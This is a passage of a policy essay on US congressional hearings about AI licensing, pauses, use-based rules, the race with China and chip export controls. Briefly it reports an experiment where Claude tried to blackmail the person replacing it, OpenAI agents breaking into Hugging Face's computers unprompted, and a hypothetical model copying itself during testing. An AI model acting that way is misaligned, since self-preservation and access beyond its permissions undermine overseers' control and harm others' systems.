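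Pacing requires regular accounts rather than a single yes-or-no check. To enforce Kokotajlo's 10 percent limit, auditors would need to know a company's total computing power and what every large job was for. Companies and auditors would constantly argue over how to classify the jobs. If Tern writes code for a paying customer and the company later trains on the results, part of that work is research. A company could also call an experiment "safety research", sometimes honestly, since teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. Auditors could probably catch a company that reported 10 percent and used 50, but perhaps not one that used 15.

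A ban on superintelligence has the same problem as a license to train, because it depends on what a system can do. The regulator would have to predict from smaller models whether the next one will be superintelligent, or else allow the training and hope to stop it in time. Sanders and Casar presumably added the precursor characteristics for this reason, since testers can look for them in existing models. They make the ban easier to enforce by making it much broader. Without them, the prison terms would deter an executive who knew that the next model would be superintelligent, but not one who sincerely expected it to fall just short.

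## The case against licenses, approvals and pauses

Most witnesses who opposed licenses, approvals or pauses accepted rules about what people do with AI, but didn't want a government body to decide which models a company may build or release. In 2023 the main witnesses for this view came from IBM and Nvidia. By May 2025 its best-known advocate was Altman, who had called for licensing two years earlier.

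### Rules for uses instead of models

Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified beside Altman and Marcus in May 2023. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, she asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself". She thought of AI as a tool that can be used for harmless or dangerous work, so she wanted the strictest rules to apply to the uses that put people at most risk.

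Suppose a bank uses Tern, the imaginary model from earlier, to decide who gets a loan, while a bookshop uses it to recommend novels. Under Montgomery's plan, Congress would first define which uses are high-risk, and lending would presumably be one of them. The bank would have to assess how the system affects the public, including by testing it for bias, and attest that it had done so. The bookshop would mostly have to tell customers that they were talking to a machine and let them reach a person instead. Tern's developer would not need permission to train or release it.

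Montgomery also wanted companies to appoint a senior official for AI ethics and set up an ethics board, as IBM had. But unlike Altman and Marcus, she didn't want a new federal agency. She said AI must not bring another era of "move fast and break things", but that there was no need to "slam the brakes on innovation".

Regulating specific uses of AI, rather than the models themselves, makes a regulator's job much easier. A bank examiner already knows what unfair lending looks like, but nobody has a good definition of a safe general-purpose model. This approach also avoids regulating low-risk uses, such as a bookshop's.

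However, some dangers don't arise from any particular use. If Tern copies itself to another computer while its developer is still testing it, there is no bank, customer or high-risk application for the rules to cover. Montgomery told the senators that AI systems were "within our control today". That was reasonable to say of the models of 2023, but her plan depends on it remaining true.

### Dally's doubts about control and containment

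When Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, testified that September, he called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction, not reality", according to the transcript Miller published. Dally said that an AI model is a program limited by its training, its inputs and the kind of output it produces, so people will always decide how much power to give it.

Blumenthal asked how to keep the fiction from coming true. According to a summary by Tiber Creek Group (2023), a government-relations firm, Dally clarified that he meant only uncontrollable general intelligence, not all autonomous systems. He wanted people involved in every critical application and close monitoring of what goes into a system, to prevent harmful results.

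Dally's argument shows that people can keep control of AI, but they may not do so. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers without being told to. Dally could fairly reply that OpenAI still chose what access to give them, but then safety depends on each company's restraint, which supporters of licensing don't want to rely on.

He also argued that nobody could contain the technology. Researchers had published the algorithms, developers had released many tools and models for anyone to use, and people could send software around the world instantly. He said that "no nation and certainly no company controls a choke point", that other countries would build AI systems with or without American parts, and that rules would be effective only if many countries cooperated.

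This is a much better argument against a pause than against a license. A country can require approval for the medicines sold in its pharmacies even if factories abroad make whatever they like. But if a pause is meant to keep a dangerous AI capability from being developed anywhere, one developer who carries on can defeat it.

The claim about choke points is also doubtful for frontier models. Altman told senators in 2025 that a developer needs computing power, algorithms and data to make the best models. If so, a shortage of chips can hold a developer back even when the algorithms are public. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, told the same hearing that the best chips help a great deal, but that people can get a lot done without them. Dally and Su both worked for companies that limits on chips would hurt, though this doesn't make them wrong.

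Dally was open to some licensing. He thought AI services in high-risk sectors could need "enhanced licensing and certification requirements", with lighter rules elsewhere. Like Montgomery, he favored regulating an AI system according to its use.

### The Commerce Committee hearing of May 2025

By the time Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, Republicans controlled it and Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the Commerce Committee. Cruz announced that the hearing would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, 2025). Altman testified with Su, Brad Smith of Microsoft, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, described the lawmakers as "largely friendly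 and deferential".

Cruz said the country had to choose between entrepreneurial freedom and "the command and control policies of Europe". His main evidence was the internet. In the 1990s Congress deregulated telecommunications and temporarily limited how states could tax the internet, and an American boom followed. He said the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, but America's was now more than 50 percent larger. He also cited a European Commission report that only 6 percent of global AI startup funding went to EU firms, which he said the report blamed on Europe's regulation.

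This comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from regulation. Cruz credited nearly all of America's extra growth to technology and shale energy, and internet law had little effect on shale. The internet era also had drawbacks. When Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked whether that era had done a good job of protecting children, Altman answered, "I would say not particularly."

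Cruz objected to much more than licenses. *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, quotes him describing government guidance documents as "something out of Orwell" and complaining that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that he now seemed to oppose measures in bills the committee had approved the year before. One would have had the government develop AI standards and testbeds, and another would have set up a certification system. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat, wanted to revive such bills.

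Later Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to copy the EU and create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." In May 2023 Altman had suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for the most capable models.

Altman said that people around the world would choose a better foreign product if rules held American companies back. He worried about limits on training data, building infrastructure and making chips. He was also "nervous about standards being set too early", though he didn't mind the government adopting standards once the industry had worked them out.

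Su said she agreed. Smith, who in 2023 had called licensing indispensable in some high-risk cases, now warned that "preapproval requirements including at state levels" would slow innovation. Intrator objected only to having many different rules, saying that a "patchwork of regulatory overlays" would cause friction. Cruz overstated the agreement in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, where he said all four had agreed that the heavy-handed approach would be disastrous.

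Cruz also chose a poor example of such an approach. He compared SB 1047, a California bill, to a department of motor vehicles for AI models, and said that it had been "overwhelmingly defeated". In fact, the state legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it. Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* says the bill would have required frontier developers to tell the state that they were training a model, share their safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. These requirements are real burdens, but developers could have met them without waiting for anyone's approval.

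Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, spoke next and said he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing "European style preapproval". He asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it wasn't and that "some policy is good", but that he had become more afraid it could go too far. He said people want products that are generally safe, and when they board a plane they don't think about testing it themselves. Schatz called this an excellent example, but it better supports the case for preapproval, because passengers can relax partly thanks to FAA certification.

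Cruz ended by asking about a ten-year "learning period" in which states could not issue comprehensive AI regulation. Altman wasn't sure what that meant, but liked the idea of one light federal approach. Smith said it would help to let the federal government lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews and the like". He still seemed open to some federal review before release, and may mainly have objected to states imposing their own.

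That same month, the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI regulation and put a version of Cruz's idea into its budget proposal. The text Mowshowitz quoted barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. This is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. Mowshowitz objected that Congress offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. Montgomery's plan would have needed federal rules, since it relied on strict rules for dangerous uses.

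### Why did Altman's position change?

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Altman stopped supporting licenses. Several explanations fit some of the evidence, and more than one could be true.

One explanation is politics. In 2023 a Democratic chairman had invited Altman to discuss how to restrain AI, and in 2025 a Republican chairman wanted to discuss how to build more of it. Altman had also joined President Trump in January 2025 to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of OpenAI, made the plausible guess that Altman was trying to "represent his business and fit in with the vibes".

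OpenAI also had far more to lose from a few months' delay than it did in 2023. Altman recalled that ChatGPT had been "a curiosity" at his first hearing, whereas more than 500 million people now used it each week. But critics in 2023 said that OpenAI would benefit from licenses because they would keep competitors out. Self-interest could therefore explain both positions, so it doesn't help much to explain the change.

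Altman's own explanation was that he had "learned more about how the world works". His most specific example was the EU, where he said models go through a long process before release. He told Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, that OpenAI staff had an in-joke about announcing a great new feature that was "not available in the EU". This is some evidence that rules cause delay, but not that the models were less dangerous than he had thought.

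By his own forecasts, the systems he had wanted to license were getting close. In 2023 he told Hirono that licenses were for later systems, as companies approached artificial general intelligence. In his 2025 written statement, he was confident that OpenAI would reach it while Trump was in office, and he expected it to create new risks.

Finally, Altman's objection may have been narrower than it sounded. Cruz had asked about a "heavy handed" European process, and Altman could consistently reject that while supporting a license for a handful of extremely capable models. He also told Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that a risk-based approach made a lot of sense to him. But he had a good opportunity to mention such a license when Schatz followed up, and he didn't. What he asked for in 2026 makes this explanation harder to believe.

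### Practical benefits, then funded tests

On March 3, 2026, a Commerce subcommittee chaired by Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". The organizers deliberately shifted the focus from doomsday scenarios to medicine, factories and robots, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*. Three of the four witnesses came from industry.

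Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI, a medical software company, testified that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable an estimated 800,000 Americans a year. Brittany Ng of Siemens reported that industrial AI had cut machine downtime by 50 percent. She asked lawmakers to treat industrial AI differently from consumer AI, which is close to Montgomery's idea of regulating by use. The fourth witness, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, said the country had missed its 2019 goal of doubling AI research funding, and he wanted federal support for regional AI centers.

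Testimony like this is part of the moral case against approvals, because delay can hurt people too. If an AI tool prevented 1 percent of those 800,000 injuries and deaths, it would spare 8,000 people a year, so a six-month wait for approval would leave 4,000 more people injured or dead.

But a license for frontier models would not affect most software that looks for strokes on hospital scans, and that software generally has to wait for FDA clearance already. Some of the benefits will also depend on someone checking that the tools work. Legis1 also noted that ECRI, a patient-safety organization, had put the misuse of AI chatbots at the top of its list of health hazards for 2026.

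Altman returned to Washington that June with a more specific proposal. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with his message as saying he wanted Congress to reject any requirement for federal approval before a model's release. He instead asked for more money for AI testing at the Commerce Department, and for more government scientists who understand cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Trump had just signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily let the government test their models for up to 30 days before full release.

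Suppose Tern's developer agrees to this, and on day 20 the testers find that Tern can help someone make a biological weapon. They can warn the company and perhaps embarrass it, but the company can still release Tern on day 31. Most companies probably wouldn't, since the scandal and the lawsuits could ruin them. Approval rules are meant to stop a company that would release it anyway, or one that sincerely thinks the testers are wrong.

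In September, industry leaders were asking for regulation again. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their warnings about AI's potential harm as "increasingly urgent" and reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. By the end of the month, as Kokotajlo noted, Altman had endorsed pacing. This doesn't necessarily contradict what he had told lawmakers in June, since a person can want AI development to slow down without wanting an official to approve each model.

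### Speed and the cost to small firms

Witnesses' most common objection in 2025 was that approvals are slow. Delay is unusually expensive in AI. Altman wrote in his statement that the cost of using a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold every year. At that rate, if Tern waits six months for approval, the price of what it can do will fall by about two thirds before it earns anything. During a 30-day review, the price would fall by only about 17 percent. The length of the review therefore matters a great deal, but few opponents said how long a review they could accept.

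Intrator wanted "stable predictable policy frameworks" because data centers are very expensive and take years to plan. An approval rule adds the risk that a company will pay for a data center and training and then not be allowed to sell the model. A clear standard published in advance would reduce that risk but not remove it.

Amodei gave the most direct reply in 2023, when he said that strict safety standards might necessarily slow development. If the danger is real, the rules are meant to cause some delay. In 2025, Cantwell argued instead that shared technical standards, like the ones that let computers exchange web pages, had made the internet grow faster. Intrator agreed that a common vocabulary speeds things up. Cantwell was right about standards, but they differ from approvals, since nobody needed the government's permission to put up a web page.

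Cruz worried more about small companies. He said Biden's approach had inspired state laws that threatened to burden startups with heavy compliance costs. Dally wanted AI tools to be available to everyone, "not concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms". Altman had addressed this concern in 2023 by proposing to exempt smaller developers, which still seems like a good solution for licensing.

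Concern for small firms gives less support to Montgomery's alternative, precision regulation, which would regulate uses of AI. A four-person startup that makes hiring software would be far below any threshold for frontier models, so it would not need a license. But hiring is probably a high-risk use, so under precision regulation the startup might have to produce an impact assessment. Regulating uses could easily burden more small firms than licensing a few giant models would.

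### Weak tests and inexperienced regulators

Altman's concern about setting standards too early is strongest for approval rules, because a bad test can keep a safe model off the market or let a dangerous one through. Smith told Cantwell that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is where standards "go to be adopted", but not necessarily where they are first created. When Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes, while Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." He was more supportive in written answers afterward, saying NIST could help develop better evaluations and give the industry a common vocabulary for safety.

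Supporters of approval had already conceded that the tests were poor. In 2023 Amodei proposed improving the tests and starting soon, while Russell said that difficulty was no excuse for developers. If nobody can tell whether a product is safe, that is at least as much a reason to hold it back as to release it. This argument seems right when the stakes are high, as with a model that might help start a pandemic, but excessive for a model that sometimes gets a date wrong.

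Opponents also doubted that officials could regulate AI competently. Cruz mocked the idea that AI engineers "lack the intelligence to responsibly build AI without the bureaucrats". Some Democrats shared the doubt. Durbin said in 2023 that Congress was "not designed" for rapid technological change, and that the Senate's purpose was to slow things down. Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, wrote in a 2025 question to Altman that the country lacked both the standards and the trained workforce to evaluate AI models.

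Marcus had given the best reply in 2023, when he asked for independent scientists to review models that even their makers don't fully understand. The engineers may be brilliant, but they are judging their own work with a lot of money at stake. The government's lack of expertise also isn't permanent. Altman told Cantwell that OpenAI had a "constructive partnership" with the government's AI Safety Institute, and he credited its skilled technical experts when answering Rosen. If Congress hires the scientists he asked for in June 2026, the competence objection to approvals will weaken. Those scientists would do most of the work that approvals require, and the remaining disagreement would be about whether their conclusions should be binding.

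### Is existing law enough?

Dally said that industry-specific laws already cover many uses of AI. Discrimination in lending is illegal whether a person or a program makes the decision, and the same safety officials handle a car crash whether or not software was driving. New rules could duplicate or contradict these laws.

Blumenthal answered this at the start of the September 2023 hearing, before Dally had spoken. He said nobody thinks the country's laws on airline and drug safety make rules for medical devices or cars unnecessary, and that laws against discrimination at work likewise don't remove the need for laws against discrimination in voting. In his view, each kind of risk needs protections designed for it.

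His comparison shows that a new technology can need new rules, but not that AI does. That depends on whether AI creates risks that no existing regulator covers. Existing regulators mostly cover the risks of using AI in loans, cars and medical scans, so Dally and Montgomery have the stronger argument there. But no bank examiner or car-safety official is responsible for checking what a model can do while its developer is still training it, or for stopping the developer if the results are alarming.

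## Would American limits give China the lead?

Members of both parties have also objected that limits on American developers would let China overtake them. The objection depends on four premises:

1. China would keep developing AI at full speed if the United States slowed down.
2. The American lead is small enough that a slowdown could lose it.
3. Losing the lead would be worse than the dangers that the limits would reduce.
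4. The two countries can't agree to slow down together, because neither could check that the other was complying.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If China were five years behind, for example, a one-year pause would not give it the lead, whatever it did. The argument is also much stronger against a long pause than against a 30-day review before release.

### Rounds's question about a pause

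Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, made most of this argument on April 19, 2023, at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. He brought up the recent open letter asking for a pause. Defense Daily's *SASC Cybersecurity Panel Witnesses Push Back Against Suggestion of Pause* identified it as the Future of Life Institute's letter. Rounds thought the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead". He asked the three witnesses whether other countries would consider a break, and what would happen if only the United States slowed down.

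All three witnesses at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) rejected a pause. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organization RAND, said that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to arrange, and he doubted that democracies would use the time well. Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days", apart from giving the advantage to an adversary. Josh Lospinoso of Shift5, a weapons cybersecurity company, expected adversaries to continue and the United States to lose its influence over the ethics of military AI. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, later told the witnesses, "There is not going to be a pause."

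The hearing was about military uses of AI, and Palantir and Shift5 both sell to the military, so it isn't surprising that none of the witnesses wanted to stop. But they accepted more regulation than might be expected. Matheny asked for a "licensing regime" covering large models, the computing used to train them and the publication of their weights. He wanted companies to report large training runs to the government, and cloud providers to check customers' identities before letting them train large models. Sankar said he would welcome regulation, and Lospinoso thought it was "unfortunately" needed. These witnesses feared losing to China as much as anyone who has testified, and saw that as a reason not to stop, but they still thought the government should set rules.

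Matheny said the strongest argument for a pause was that American labs needed time to improve their cybersecurity so that adversaries couldn't steal their models. Christiano gave much the same reason for a pause in 2026. If China can copy a model soon after an American company trains it, the company's speed also benefits China. Lospinoso pointed out that secrecy only delays the spread of knowledge. But a lead is just the time it takes others to catch up, so this seems like a weak objection.

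### Beall's two races

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party discussed the same worry on June 25, 2025. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, said the country was in "a new Cold War" with AI at its center. The official transcript is titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank, thought the United States could lose in two ways. It could "take counsel of our fears" and slow down until China overtook it, or it could carelessly let China keep taking its technology. When Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow America down, Mahnken said, "Absolutely." He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks.

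Mark Beall, who had helped start the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, argued that there were two races. He wanted America to win the first, a familiar contest for commercial, military and political advantage, through deregulation and faster adoption. He described the second, a race toward superintelligence, as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such a system whichever country built it. He asked Congress for a classified program to test models for this danger. If uncontrollable AI seemed imminent, he also wanted a narrow dialogue with China about safeguards.

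Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took a position between these two. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) called winning "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" because developers also had to get safety right. He told the members that AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027.

The members asked about loss of control more than one might expect from a committee on China:

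- Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, said that nobody should release artificial general intelligence, American or Chinese, "until we know it is safe". He was working on a bill to require this kind of AI to follow human values and the laws that apply to people.
- Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail the person in charge of replacing it. Clark told him not to worry, because companies do this research and publish it. Dunn wasn't sure he felt "a lot better".
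- Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that does its own research, and where the red line should be. Beall put it at a system that could build its successors. Clark said you wouldn't want a model that occasionally tries blackmail to design the next one.
- Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everyone. She had run out of time, so she requested written answers.

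Peter Wildeford called this the most serious discussion of artificial general intelligence that Congress had ever held. Mowshowitz, who quotes him at length in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, was less impressed. He complained that most of the hearing took the importance of winning for granted, and that Clark kept reassuring members when he should have alarmed them.

Clark's answers on whether safety slows companies down are also hard to reconcile. He told Johnson that he saw no tradeoff so far, because safer AI would sell better, just as airbags and seat belts had enlarged the market for cars. But when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, then asked whether some high-risk systems should need mandatory third-party checks, Clark replied that the question showed the difficulty of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible". He said it was too early to decide because good tests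 didn't exist yet.

Both answers could be right, because a company may earn money by making its model more reliable and still lose time waiting for an inspector. Only the delay matters to the argument about China, so Clark's comparison with cars doesn't answer Johnson's question about binding limits.

### Would China keep going?

The question came up again on September 30, 2026, at the hearing on rogue AI agents, where Hawley called for new regulation. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described his position as at odds with much of his party. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", since slowing down could put the country at a disadvantage if China didn't do the same. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, who wanted development to continue with stronger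 safeguards.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted this "whole China hypothesis". Liu reported that Gallego asked why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents "go crazy" in an economy and society it closely controls.

Gallego's argument is good evidence that Beijing is willing to restrict technology. Beijing had already begun restricting AI in 2023, when Sankar told senators that China wanted generative models to display socialist characteristics and not help anyone overthrow the state. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could sway opinion. This is, in a sense, a form of pre-release approval, which American senators were still discussing when China adopted it.

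But the Chinese rules mostly concern the output of models offered to the public. They don't cover systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to people in China, so they wouldn't stop a laboratory from training a dangerous one. Clark testified that the Chinese company DeepSeek tested its models for agreement with party doctrine and did no other safety work. China built some of the world's largest internet companies while heavily restricting the internet, and it could similarly keep uncontrolled agents away from the public while still racing to build better agents.

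Chinese policy has since expanded beyond political content. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, and said one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposal shows that Beijing will accept some cost to its own companies, but not that it would slow their research.

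Ernst is therefore probably right that China wouldn't pause just because America did. But neither she nor Gallego had direct evidence about whether it would pause in exchange for an American pause. Mahnken's suspicion that nobody in China discusses the risks looks too strong, since a Beijing researcher joined Sanders's 2026 panel about those risks. The most useful evidence would be a Chinese regulator holding back a powerful model because of fears about control, or Beijing's response to a specific American offer. The United States could make such an offer without slowing down first.

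### How much of a lead is there to lose?

The answer depends partly on what people measure. Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarizes hearings, reported testimony from March 2025 that America was ahead in computing, China was ahead in data, and the two were level in algorithms. In May, Altman told Cruz that the United States led but that China was not far behind, according to Fox Business. Clark said in June that China was multiple years from matching the best chip manufacturing. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, replied that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added only a little over 50.

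The gap between American and Chinese models is smaller than the gap in chips. In late 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, but China led among models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon released Ergo on December 1 as an American alternative, but China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Leading American companies had stronger models that they hadn't released, so comparing public models may understate their lead.

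America could lose a lead of only months, but some limits would hardly affect it. Suppose the lead is eight months, and a law requires a 30-day government review before Tern, the imaginary model from earlier, goes on sale. The developer can keep using Tern for its own research during the review, so the next model need not arrive later. The company would lose a month of sales, but America's technical lead could stay at eight months.

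A six-month pause on training is much riskier. If China continued at full speed, the American lead would shrink to two months. But Mahnken described China as a "fast follower" whose innovation draws on other countries' work. If half of China's progress depended on copying new American models, and the pause stopped that half, China would gain only three months, leaving the United States five months ahead.

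The true fraction could be much lower than half, but it probably isn't zero. On April 16, 2026, the House Select Committee on the CCP held a hearing on China's efforts to acquire frontier AI despite export controls. One method is distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers, according to the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (2026). Mowshowitz concluded from Mahnken's description that if America speeds up whenever a fast follower gets close, the follower can speed up too.

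Limits might help America in other ways. Matheny thought that sensible guardrails would win over allies looking for guidance, and Clark thought that American safety standards would persuade foreigners to buy American products. In PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also argued that the country could improve safety without losing. Safety standards could plausibly attract customers who worry about reliability, but these benefits would do less to offset a long delay in training.

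Researchers could measure the gap better by regularly giving the best models from both countries the same unpublished tests. They could also study cases where an American company holds a model back. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min described a 2026 model that its developer offered only to select customers because the model could apparently get past traditional cybersecurity. If Chinese developers took unusually long to match such models, copying must matter a lot, and a pause would shrink the lead less than Rounds feared.

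### Is losing the lead worse than losing control?

Cruz told Fox Business that losing the race would be "catastrophic". Torres compared the contest to the race with Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb, and expected the first country with superintelligence to set the rules for everyone else. Clark argued that AI built under an authoritarian government would carry authoritarian values whatever its engineers wanted. Mahnken feared that Chinese commanders might trust AI too much and start a war they couldn't win.

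These dangers are serious, but weighing them against the risk of going too fast also depends on how likely each outcome is. Suppose slowing down cuts the chance that people lose control of AI from 10 percent to 5, but raises the chance that China takes the lead from 10 percent to 30. It then removes 5 percentage points of one danger and adds 20 of the other, so it is worth doing only if losing control is more than four times as bad as a Chinese lead. Someone who expects a loss of control to kill everyone will easily accept that ratio, but someone who expects an expensive accident followed by better rules won't.

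Nobody at the 2023 or 2025 hearing gave estimates like these, and people could reasonably choose very different ones. Members also rarely explained what China would do with a lead of a few months. Mowshowitz noted that speakers in 2025 often equated winning with market share, without explaining how a larger share would produce lasting power.

A few months would matter most if AI began to improve itself quickly, because the leader could then pull far ahead. But developers would also have the least time to notice problems then. Torres's reason for racing and Beall's reason for caution therefore apply to the same scenario, and anyone who strongly believes one will find it hard to dismiss the other.

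The best evidence would come from research on whether developers can reliably control the strongest systems. If they can, it matters a great deal which government oversees those systems. Otherwise, winning the race would give the United States little protection. American caution wouldn't give much either if another country kept developing the systems, as Tokuda suggested. An agreement with China is therefore more valuable to people who fear losing control, although that doesn't make it easier to reach.

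### Could anyone check an agreement?

Matheny has said most clearly that nobody could do this, calling it "close to impossible." In 2025 Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Mahnken told him the world was "so far from that" because AI's development was so uncertain. Beall was more hopeful, provided the United States and China could find a way to verify compliance with any agreement.

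The United States and China might easily agree on some principles. At the July 2023 hearing, Blumenthal said China apparently accepted that AI should not control the use of nuclear weapons, according to Hendrix's *Transcript: Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation* (2023). But a promise like that is hard to verify, because inspectors would have to see how each country's military makes decisions. Large training runs would be easier to check, as with a domestic pause.

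Matheny wanted the government to invest in controls built into AI chips that would prevent anyone from training large models without safeguards. He also suggested allowing chip exports for harmless uses if someone could slow the chips down remotely. If these controls worked, a pause on large training runs would be much easier to verify than he told Rounds.

The United States could test inspections without China's cooperation. A company could volunteer a few data centers and hide a forbidden training run in one of them for inspectors to find. If they usually found it, Matheny's objection would be much weaker for large runs, though it would still apply to small experiments and secret facilities. Inspectors who usually failed even with a cooperative company would have little chance in China.

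### Limits on chips

Members of both parties more readily supported limiting China's computing power. The US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and later those of the equipment for making them. Matheny told Rounds that these controls could at least delay China's access to high-performance computing.

In July 2023 Amodei connected the controls to rules for American companies. He advised the Judiciary subcommittee to secure the whole supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the models on companies' servers, so that America would have enough "breathing room" to impose strict standards at home without losing its lead. This is probably the best answer to the China argument that anyone gave at these hearings, because it would extend the lead before safety rules reduced it. Beall made a similar point in 2025 when he said that what matters is the two countries'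 relative speed.

Export controls appeal to both parties partly because much of the burden falls on China. American AI developers may even benefit if fewer foreign customers compete for chips. The main American losers are chipmakers such as Nvidia, though Krishnamoorthi showed the select committee a chart of Nvidia's revenue reaching new highs after the controls began. A senator can also support export controls without deciding whether Anthropic or OpenAI needs a license.

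By the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on June 11, 2026, members of both parties wanted tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to New Kerala's *US Senate Hearing Highlights AI Race With China, Bipartisan Concerns* (2026). Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat, promoted three bills, each with a Republican partner:

| Bill | Republican named by Warren | What it would do |
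|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Jim Banks | Ban exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts | Keep China from getting equipment to make advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton | Track chips to detect smuggling |

Warren asked David Feith, who had served on Trump's National Security Council, whether Congress should pass all three. Feith said yes, praised the bipartisanship, and warned that selling chips to China would help it compete with American companies to sell cloud computing in other countries. Warren then urged the chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, to hold a markup that month. Scott asked whether she was yielding the rest of her time, according to her account in the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

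Trump, by contrast, had lifted restrictions on Nvidia's chip sales in May, Legis1 reported. Warren accused the administration of rewarding Nvidia for its donations and its chief executive's attention to the president. Her accusation doesn't prove there was a deal. But the policy change casts doubt on the claim that competition with China rules out domestic limits, because a government that feared losing a narrow lead would presumably be reluctant to sell its rival the most important input.

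Chip controls also have weaknesses. Smugglers got an estimated 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in 2024, according to a study Beall cited. He warned that Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips through cloud services, or download open American models and run them on chips they already had. Mahnken said that controls on nuclear technology had worked fairly well because only a small group had the materials and knowledge, and he expected China to get better at making what it couldn't buy. If that happens, America will also lose the chance to build safeguards into China's chips, which could make an agreement harder to verify.

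Warren invited Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to the June hearing, but he declined. She said he had claimed there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China. On December 3, Huang told senators he now believed smugglers were diverting computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Huang said Nvidia had followed the export rules, and that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. If that is right, punishing Nvidia would do little to stop the smuggling, and Congress would do better to track chips after Nvidia sells them.

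## Can AI companies be trusted to police themselves?

The case for licenses, audits and pauses depends partly on what AI companies would do without them. If the companies would test thoroughly and hold back dangerous models anyway, a law would mostly add paperwork. A senator can support chip controls, however, without an opinion on how carefully OpenAI tests its models.

There are decent reasons to think AI companies might be trusted to police themselves. A company's researchers know its models far better than any official does and can examine them throughout training. Companies also have reason to prevent accidents, which could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told senators in 2024 that a large AI disaster could set back the industry as Chernobyl set back nuclear power. And companies have sometimes done more than the law requires. In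 the spring of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the nonprofit METR study their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

Opponents of self-regulation argue that a company that delays a model bears all the losses from the delay, while much of the damage from an accident falls on other people. They add that a company may win customers by skipping precautions, since outsiders usually can't see which ones it skipped.

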